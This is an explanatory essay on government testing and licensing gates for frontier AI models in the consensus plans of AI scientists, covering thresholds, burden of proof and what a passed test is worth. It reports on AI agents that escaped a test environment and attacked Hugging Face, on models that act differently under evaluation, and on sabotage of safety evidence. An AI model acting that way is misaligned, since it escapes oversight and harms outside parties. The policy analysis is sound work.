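# Government testing as a condition for releasing AI models in scientists' consensus plans

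## The consensus documents and the kind of gate they describe

Since October 2023, leading AI scientists from China and the West have jointly proposed several plans for managing extreme risks from artificial intelligence. One is a paper in the journal *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which first circulated as a preprint, a version posted before journal publication. The others are five statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), unofficial meetings held near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The risks include AI systems that help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that shut down hospitals or power grids, and systems that escape human control.

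Most of the plans build on an idea familiar from the regulation of medicines and aircraft. A company that has built one of the most capable models should have to satisfy someone else, usually a public authority, before it trains the model further or releases it. A gate is a legal rule that bars a step until a named authority is satisfied. How firm a gate the scientists want varies from text to text, and much of the variation depends on single verbs.

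### What the state can do under each instrument

The plans concern frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. After training a model, a developer deploys it, which here means releasing it to people outside the company. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can undo that kind of release.

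Suppose a developer has just trained a frontier model that might be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Officials' options depend on which legal powers they have.

Registration requires the developer to tell the state that the model or the training run exists. Officials then know whom to ask about it, but registration alone gives them no power to refuse permission.

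Mandatory testing lets officials learn about a model. Pre-deployment tests examine its abilities and the safeguards that keep people from using the dangerous ones, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks. The developer or a state evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may run the tests. A law can require the test without attaching any consequence to the result. Officials might then learn that the model can help with the virus and still be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

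In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the state checks the developer's models, records or claims. Officials learn from the audit whether what the company told them is true, but the audit does not itself give them the power to stop a release.

A licence is permission from an authority without which an activity is unlawful, and the authority can refuse, limit or revoke it. Of the four instruments, only the licence is a gate by its nature. The other three become gates when a legislature requires a satisfactory result before release.

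The burden of proof matters as much as the instrument. Tests of the virus model may well be inconclusive, in which case the release goes ahead if the state carries the burden and waits if the developer does. A "failed test" therefore has to include weak safeguards, an inconclusive result or a rejected safety case, as well as the discovery of a dangerous ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context.

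Two more terms recur. A red line is an ability that the scientists say no AI system should have, or an action they say none should take. An early-warning threshold is a lower level of ability at which stricter checks begin.

### From Oxford to London

The dialogues began at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Four people convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some of them signed the resulting statement, which has nineteen signatories. The organisers published it on 31 October, just before the first AI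 Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The domestic proposals in the Oxford statement, which the AGORA database of AI policy documents lists as IDAIS (2023), start with mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold and independent third-party audits. A later, stronger proposal is that before deploying a system, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that it will stay behind the red lines. For the most advanced models, they should already do so during training. In the Chinese text, which is stronger still, developers *must* prove this to regulators to obtain their approval (批准). The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Russell founded, published both versions together in its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The English can be read as a duty to persuade regulators, whereas the Chinese describes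 a permission that they grant or withhold.

In the same release, Russell said that if developers cannot make the demonstration, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Neither version of the statement makes this explicit.

The preprint *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* dates from the same month. Its 24 authors included all four convenors of the dialogues, along with the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The preprint calls for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, so that they can check for abilities such as self-replication or breaking into computer systems. For exceptionally capable future models, it goes further and uses the word "license". The *Science* version came out seven months later.

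In between came Beijing. On 10–11 March 2024 the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the second dialogue with the Beijing Academy of AI, as FAR.AI announced in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The 24 signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This meeting supplied the list of red lines to which later texts refer. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

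- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that do serious financial or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of this.

The Beijing signatories wanted models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability to be registered "immediately". They said registration should give governments sight of the most advanced AI within their borders and also "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They did not specify what those levers are. They also said developers should have to show convincingly that the red lines will not be crossed.

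The *Science* paper appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI summit opened in Seoul. It has 25 authors, the original 24 plus the Berkeley computer scientist Trevor Darrell. They kept the preprint's sentence about licensing but changed the text around it. In 2023 they wanted governments to be ready to "pause development" in response to worrying capabilities, which they changed in 2024 to "halt their development and deployment". They also added a power to restrict the systems' autonomy in key societal roles, and a closing line telling governments to build these capacities now.

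The change from "pause" to "halt" is perhaps smaller than it looks, since both versions include the qualification "until adequate protections are ready". Adding "deployment" is the bigger change, because the 2023 sentence included no power, apart from access controls, over a model that a company had already built and was about to release.

The main text of the preprint also has no safety cases or burden of proof, and it leaves the checking to regulators. By 2024 Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, partly because tests easily miss problems and partly because they doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise quickly. Some of them had signed the Oxford demand for a demonstration in the same month as the preprint, so the idea was not new to them. The 2024 paper worked it out in more detail and appeared in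 a peer-reviewed journal.

The third dialogue took place in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as co-host. Its 31 signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, the executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic. Of the five texts, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) comes closest to designing a gate. Developers *must* demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. States *should* mandate regular testing, with independent audits before deployment. For models above early-warning thresholds, states *could* require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before further training or deployment. Only the last of these provisions describes a power of approval, and it has the weakest verb. It also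 gives that power to experts, whereas the Oxford signatories had named regulators.

The Shanghai meeting followed on 22–25 July 2025, alongside China's main annual AI conference. *Special Edition* (2025), published by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive was among the signatories, says that much of the resulting statement repeats earlier ones. The main difference it identifies is that the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' control, whereas the earlier texts had placed the risks largely in the future.

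The Shanghai statement seems to set milder conditions for release than the Venice one. According to a summary in Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, developers should carry out internal checks and third-party assessments before deployment, and should disclose risks to the government if a model reaches critical capability thresholds. The organisers' summary on the IDAIS website is a little firmer and uses the word "mandating" for rigorous evaluations. Neither summary includes a requirement that an authority approve the model before release.

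The fifth and latest dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, and participants drafted and signed the text within the three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The subject had narrowed to misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and the tone had become more urgent, with the signatories expecting people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

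Their remedy also differs in kind, because it includes no demonstration to a regulator. In the full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they say governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release, and should write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they asked that authorities get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers are not the only ones to judge them.

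| Document | Date | Names on it | What must happen before training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement, IDAIS | October 2023 | 19 signatories | Developers demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that systems will not cross red lines |
| Preprint, Bengio and colleagues | October 2023 | 24 authors | Regulators get access before deployment to test for dangerous abilities |
| Beijing statement, IDAIS | March 2024 | 24 signatories | Developers register large models and training runs and show that red lines will hold |
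| *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues | May 2024 | 25 authors | Developers show that risks stay acceptable; governments stand ready to license future systems |
| Venice statement, IDAIS | September 2024 | 31 signatories | Developers make a safety case, which states could require independent experts to approve |
| Shanghai statement, as summarised by Geopolitechs | July 2025 | 32 signatories | Developers complete internal checks and third-party assessments |
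| London statement, from Tsinghua AIR | April 2026 | Scientists including the four founders | Models above agreed cyber thresholds undergo testing, and release waits where warranted |

None of these documents is law, and no government commissioned them. AGORA lists the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", which means only that the participants adopted them. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, classes such dialogues as "Track 2", the diplomatic term for unofficial talks, and adds that they have informed official negotiations. The organisers report meeting senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and write that those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' own account, and the enthusiasm it describes does not commit anyone to pass a law.

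Some signatories work outside academia. Employees of at least four AI developers, which a gate would bind, signed one or more of the statements. So did staff of Singapore's AI Safety Institute and of a Chinese institute with a large role in safety evaluation and standards, both of which might help to operate a gate.

### Where the word "license" appears

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues write that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future AI systems. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements never use the word "license" and refer instead to registration, demonstration, approval or delay. The published summaries of the Shanghai statement don't mention licences either. The claim that scientists from China and the West have jointly called for the licensing of frontier AI therefore rests on one sentence in the *Science* paper,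 which covers only exceptionally capable future systems and calls for governments to be ready to license them.

A government can be prepared to license without yet requiring licences. It could satisfy the sentence by passing a law that stays dormant until a sufficiently dangerous system is in prospect, which would fit the paper's proposal for policies that "automatically trigger" at capability milestones. The sentence applies to future systems, such as autonomous systems that could circumvent human control, and not to every frontier model on sale in 2024. The licence is for development. Release is covered by the neighbouring power to halt deployment, which leaves the developer free to act until the government uses it.

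The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, lost some of this. It said that governments must be prepared to take the lead in regulation, and that this "includes licensing the development of these systems". In this wording, being prepared applies to taking the lead rather than directly to licensing, which is presented as part of taking the lead.

The dialogues can describe a gate without using the word "licence". If a developer may not deploy a model until it satisfies a regulator, the regulator is issuing licences, whatever the law calls them. The Oxford statement comes close to this in English and closer in Chinese, but neither version has a rule for what happens if the regulator remains unsatisfied. The Venice text includes a power of approval but leaves states free not to create it. The London text has the clearest call for binding law and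 the clearest effect on a release, but that effect is a delay, the thresholds cover only cyber capabilities, and developers help set them.

The first of the dialogues' five statements may set the broadest condition, since it covers training as well as deployment and all the red lines at once. Later statements add mechanisms such as early-warning thresholds and safety cases but narrow or soften the condition itself, so the dialogues do not grow steadily stricter.

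None of the texts explains the difference in vocabulary. It can hardly come from two rival camps, because the four founders of the dialogues are also authors of the paper. A plausible guess is that several dozen people from companies, universities and public bodies who have to agree on a statement within a few days will choose gentler verbs than a smaller group revising a paper over months.

### The industries behind the idea

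Bengio and colleagues model the duty to prove safety on aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies already make safety cases. They also cite pharmaceuticals, financial systems and nuclear energy as evidence that society needs government oversight of risky technology and can use it effectively.

They limit the comparison, because they think advanced AI goes well beyond other technologies in four respects: it could act and come up with ideas without human direction, improve at an explosive pace, work against people as an adversary would, and do harm that nobody can undo. Explosive progress is a problem for regulators who rely on fixed standards, which is why the requirements tighten automatically when capabilities jump. The risk of irreversible damage strengthens the case for checking models before release, most obviously open-weight models, which a regulator cannot withdraw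 afterwards.

Of the four, adversarial behaviour causes the most difficulty for a gate that relies on testing. An aircraft flies the same whether or not it is being inspected, but the paper warns that advanced AI systems might behave differently under evaluation. It also warns that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A licensing authority could therefore conclude less from a clean result for an AI model than from one for an aircraft. The paper calls for large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a system not crossing a red line.

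## Which models would have to pass, and when

The scientists propose several rules for deciding which models must pass government testing before release, but none gives a specific figure. The closest is a remark in the *Science* paper that the most powerful systems are trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers".

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) has both the oldest and the widest trigger. It recommended mandatory registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. A derivative is a version that someone else has trained further for their own purpose. Including these makes sense because a copy of an open-weight model can do what the original can, and further training may remove its refusals. But a popular model can have thousands of derivatives. Read literally, the recommendation would require everyone who makes,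 sells or runs such a model to register, including a student with a downloaded copy.

The IDAIS signatories in Beijing left open whether computing power or capability should determine which models would have to pass. A rule that covers training runs before they start has to rely on computing power or a forecast of capability, because there is no trained model to test yet.

Under the IDAIS Venice text, models below the early-warning thresholds need "only limited testing and evaluation", while developers of models above them have to make a full safety case. All developers therefore have to do some testing to find out whether their models are above the thresholds. The signatories based this approach on companies' responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance what precautions it will take at each level of model ability.

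The automatic requirements that Bengio and colleagues propose work differently, because the progress of AI as a whole can trigger them. Under their proposal, "if progress slows, the requirements relax accordingly". The paper also recommends the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, so a model can drop out of that group without changing, once newer models overtake it.

Crossing one of London's cyber thresholds triggers pre-deployment testing, but testing is how anyone would find out that a model has crossed it. Some earlier check has to come first, perhaps the developer's own tests or an estimate from the size of the training run, but the signatories don't specify one. For biology, in the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they suggest tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories.

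### Counting operations or testing abilities

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and regulators count these operations in powers of ten. The count is fairly easy to estimate. A developer with 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total and reach 10²⁶ in about 96 days.

The developer knows these figures before the run begins. An inspector can compare them with chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records. This is one reason to monitor large data centres, as the Oxford signatories recommended.

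Computing power measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, warns that registration criteria may not track risk and that regulators would face problems of volume and evasion. A developer could split a training run between companies and report each part separately. It could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Or it could let a finished model do more computing for each answer, which improves results without adding to the training total. Developers already do the last two for commercial reasons, so a compute threshold can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

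A capability threshold is closer to what worries the scientists, but it requires a model to test and a tester who tries hard to draw out dangerous abilities. A tester who barely tries will probably miss them, even in good faith. Looking back in 2024 on the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, though the company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

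The same review shows how hard it is to leave a margin below a threshold. Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" mentioned in the policy. It could not predict such buffers with confidence using its existing techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. This poses a difficulty for the Venice proposal, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if it comes far enough before the red line.

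In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

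The two measures may work best in sequence. The amount of computing power used to train a model is known early and hard to dispute, so it can determine which developers have to report and test. The abilities found in testing can then determine what those developers must do next. This system would still miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power, unless the authority could also require tests for models below the threshold.

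### The numbers now in law

The European Union's AI Act comes close to this arrangement. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, so they may have to do so before training ends.

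California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. None of the three laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

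Revenue is a poor proxy for danger, because a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could train a model as capable as a large company's. Revenue does show whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, which is a fair reason to give small firms lighter duties.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also goes out of date as training algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the *Science* paper that these algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 2.5ᵗ operations after *t* years.

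| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |

If a model only just meets the Californian definition today, developers could almost immediately build an equally capable one that falls below it. After about two and a half years, they could build one that also falls below the European threshold.

The cost falls faster, because chips also become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, according to the paper. Together, the two gains cut the cost by a factor of 3.5 a year, or about 43 over three years. A training run that costs $100 million now would then cost a little over $2 million, so far more people could afford it.

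Meanwhile, the leading models are being trained with more computation. According to the paper, investment in training them is tripling each year. With chips improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, that would buy 4.2 times as many operations each year, so a developer using 10²⁶ operations today would use about 7 × 10²⁷ in three years. A threshold left at 10²⁶ would by then cover many models far behind the leaders, and would miss models that matched today's best with fewer operations.

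These are averages from 2024 or earlier, and they may change. The resources needed to produce a particular ability may also fall faster or more slowly than the average. But the trends are clear enough that a legislature that writes a threshold into a statute should also give someone the power to change it. A regulator that wants to test only frontier models would raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to keep testing models with a given dangerous ability would have to lower it by a factor of 2.5 each year.

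### Before training, inside the company or at release

A government can block a model before training, during training or at release. Before training, officials have only a plan, a chip count and a forecast, but if they stop a dangerous model then, it never exists and nobody can steal it. During training, they can test unfinished versions. At release, they have the most evidence, but the developer has already spent the money to build the model and may have been using it for months.

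Oxford's demonstration to regulators and Venice's optional approval would apply to both training and release. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of model development. They criticised the rules of the time for often leaving out "R&D-stage systems", or models still in research and development. London's provisions on cyber capabilities focus on release.

After training a model, a company's own staff and software may use it before it is released to outsiders. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not treat this internal use as a separate stage, and it is unclear whether "deployment" includes it. An incident in July 2026 showed why this matters.

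OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion primarily to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the models lacked the kind of safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, and OpenAI did not find out about the breach until about a week later.

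A testing requirement for release would not have applied to the main model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. Even an excellent review of the company's public products would have examined safeguards that the research model did not have.

Requiring a test before internal use would not solve this problem by itself, because the agents were taking a test of dangerous capabilities, which is what such a rule would call for. Testing a model means using it, so a rule for this stage would have to begin with the conditions of the test, such as whether the model can reach the internet and whether anyone is monitoring it.

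The trouble may have begun earlier. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's timeline starts on 7 May with a training run for an experimental, unreleased model, and inferred that the company was still training the model rather than evaluating a finished one. OpenAI's own account partly supports this. Forlini quotes the company's finding that unintended communication among its agents "rose sharply over the course of training". The company also conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

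Auditors with access during training might have seen those signals, or they might have missed them, as OpenAI's staff did. One incident is not enough to show how often an earlier check would help, but it is evidence against the assumption that a model is harmless until customers can use it.

Theft and misuse by staff are further reasons to look inside the company, as is the possibility that a model sabotages its work there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that, in the near term, sabotage is most relevant to systems used extensively within major AI companies. Such a system might be able to manipulate the training of its successors, and even the evidence people use to judge its safety. If it manipulated that evidence, an inspector reviewing the model before release would be relying on a distorted record.

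Some checks on internal use already exist. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the company's review process before internal deployment. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither lets an outside authority block a model's internal use.

Requiring full approval at every stage would slow all of a developer's work, including safety research. Developers produce many experimental models and intermediate versions, most of which they discard, and they would have to wait weeks for permission to run each one. One possible compromise, based on Venice's two tiers, is for developers to secure and monitor all large experiments but seek approval only for models past an early-warning threshold.

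### A threshold met on a forecast

Proof that a model has a dangerous ability can come only after the model exists. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to address risks from next-generation systems before taking high-risk actions, and the London signatories wrote that preparing before capabilities emerge "must now be the default posture". Both positions require acting on a prediction. Anthropic did so in November 2026, under a threshold it had written for itself.

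The threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Under its policy, Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it if its staff "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

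Doubling here means two years of ordinary progress in one. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times more efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated sooner. If algorithmic progress doubled too, efficiency would rise by 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25 times a year, and the three years in the table above would shrink to eighteen months.

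On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

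The case for using a forecast is that the measurements arrive late. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is months old. As Zinner also reports, Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

The measurements were also close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On the same day, 5 November, METR published a wider assessment,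 which AP (2026) summarised as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

So informed people with overlapping evidence disagreed about whether a threshold had been met. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the measurement error. A law with the same threshold would invite the same argument, and a product launch would depend on the answer.

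Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason may be a good one commercially, and perhaps even for safety, but the public cannot judge whether the determination was right. A regulator would need to see the unredacted forecasts.

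The government would also need its own forecasts. Anthropic declared a threshold met under a voluntary policy because of its own prediction, but a developer whose release depended on staying below the threshold would have a reason to predict slower progress.

The policy itself contains a partial remedy. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that trigger less demanding precautions, which is very similar to Venice's early-warning idea. If the first step is not demanding, an authority can reasonably require it on uncertain evidence and keep the more demanding steps for when it knows more.

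### Whether thresholds would burden harmless work

Bengio and colleagues did not want the rules to burden research or uses that pose little danger, and warned against "undue bureaucratic hurdles for small, predictable AI models". They anticipated the objection that most AI research endangers nobody and that thresholds will catch some of it anyway.

At present, a compute threshold provides this protection almost by itself. A university group that ran 100 chips of the kind in the earlier example for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the European threshold and less than a three-hundredth of the Californian one, so the group would have nothing to file under either.

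The protection would weaken if regulators lowered the threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms. The university's budget would also buy 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so the gap between the group and the threshold would shrink by a factor of 3.5 annually. If the threshold started at the Californian number, the group would reach it in less than five years. By then the group could build a model about as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start. Whether that would still count as harmless work depends on what the model can do and how much society's defences have improved by then.

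Even today, a small model can be unpredictable. Guha and colleagues note that AI models much smaller than chatbots can predict new toxic compounds. An exemption based on size alone would cover such a model, though it may be easier to misuse than a large weather-forecasting model. The paper sensibly requires a model to be predictable as well as small, but someone has to establish that it is predictable, which brings back some of the paperwork the exemption was meant to remove.

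Around the time of the first dialogue, Guha and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about gates aimed at language models. They argued that it was unclear how much these models added to the risk of biological weapons, since many might mostly repeat what was already on the internet or in libraries. Later evidence counts against this argument. The London signatories, in the text from Tsinghua AIR, cite controlled studies in which AI systems gave substantial help with virology protocols compared with internet access alone. Guha and colleagues' point about mismatched criteria still holds, since it doesn't depend on that evidence.

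They also warn that licensing may favour established companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. Exempting small models does not help a small company that has a large model. Anthropic, one of the established companies, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens and notes that one analysis might cover a whole category of models, so that each release would not need its own.

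A threshold can reasonably cover more harmless work when crossing it places a lighter burden on the developer. Registering a model that turns out to be safe might take an afternoon, but waiting for experts to approve its safety case could take months, and a small laboratory might abandon the project. Oxford's broad coverage of copies and derivatives is therefore easier to defend for registration than it would be for approval, provided that someone who downloads a registered model does not have to prove its safety again.

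## What a developer would have to show

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a developer whose model is above the threshold should not be allowed to release it just because the developer's own tests found nothing wrong. Their argument rests partly on a factual claim about how much tests can reveal and partly on a judgment about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. People who accept the factual claim can still disagree about the judgment.

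### Why a clean result is not enough

A tester who gets a model to break into a secured computer has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The tester may have phrased the task badly, stopped too early or left out a tool the model needed. According to the *Science* paper, dangerous-capability tests in 2024 amounted to spot checks and attempted demonstrations in particular settings. A model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or months later, after someone has trained it further or connected it to better software. Testers can hardly design tests for abilities nobody has thought of, and some abilities appear without anyone having programmed them, so people often discover them only after release.

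The authors conclude that society cannot treat powerful frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". Companies sell most software on roughly that basis, and few people object, because a bad release usually does limited harm and the company can fix it the following week. The authors' conclusion therefore depends both on the weakness of tests and on the premise that a wrong release could do far more harm than a wrong delay. They accept that premise because they think a loss of control over AI could be irreversible and could end in large-scale loss of life. A reader who finds this far-fetched could agree with everything they write about testing and still want the state to show that a product is unsafe before stopping it.

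The authors give developers the job of producing better evidence. They doubt governments' expertise and point out that developers have in-depth experience with their own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the same imbalance. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they don't disclose much of it. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't support the conclusion that developers should have to produce the evidence.

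The file also warrants suspicion, because the developer knows the most about the model, has the most to gain from its approval, and chooses what to include. The *Science* paper calls for governments to have outside experts assess the file and to hold developers liable if their safety claims later prove false.

According to the ITU, the industry's tests under its frontier safety policies often look for dangerous abilities that developers hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable. An engineer who wants to open a bridge shows what load it can carry and why, rather than just reporting that it hasn't collapsed yet. Similarly, the scientists want AI developers to make a positive argument for safety, with test results as one part of the evidence.

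### What a pass is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much uncertainty can remain after a model passes a test. Of 1,000 models, 200 have some dangerous ability. The test catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800.

The test stops 160 of the dangerous models and misses 40. It also stops 40 harmless models and passes 760. So 800 models pass, 40 of which are dangerous. Cutting the risk to a quarter of what it was is valuable, but a model that has passed still has a 5% chance of having the ability.

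If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, it misses 120 of them. Then 120 of the 880 models that pass are dangerous, or about 14%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test that the model has the ability, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, then:

chance after a pass = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

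| Chance before the test | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 96% | 25% | 1.3% |

In the third row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, so a pass gives no evidence that a model is harmless. The fourth row has the original test but a higher starting chance. As models improve, the next one is more likely to have a given ability, so a clean result on the same test is less reassuring. A developer might reasonably dispute the starting figure, which someone has to estimate from earlier models and the size of the training run.

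An authority that thinks 5% is too high could order a second test, but the two tests probably wouldn't fail independently of each other. If the testers don't know the technique that brings the ability out, they will miss the same 40 models again. If the tests did fail independently, a model that passed both would have only about a 1% chance of having the ability.

The authority could also lower the level of ability at which it stops a model. For example, if the danger is a model that can carry out a complete attack on a company's network, the authority might stop any model that completes half the steps, because a model with the full ability will probably still get halfway even if it does badly in the test. In the last row of the table, this raises the catch rate to 96% and the false alarm rate to 25%. Only 8 of the 608 models that pass are then dangerous, but the authority stops 200 harmless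 models instead of 40.

This is one way to understand the call by Bengio and colleagues for "large safety margins", which they say could be smaller with better tests. A bad test thus mainly burdens developers of harmless models, which gives them a reason to pay for a better one.

A margin also has to last as models improve. In some areas, the performance of frontier systems doubles every eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate, the leading models would use up a twofold margin in eight months and a sixfold margin in about 21. This matters most when a developer wants one approval to cover a series of models. A single released model changes more slowly, although its users keep finding better ways to use it.

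### How well the tests work

Measuring how often testers find hidden abilities is hard, because researchers would need a set of models known to have them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more indirect, and most of it is discouraging.

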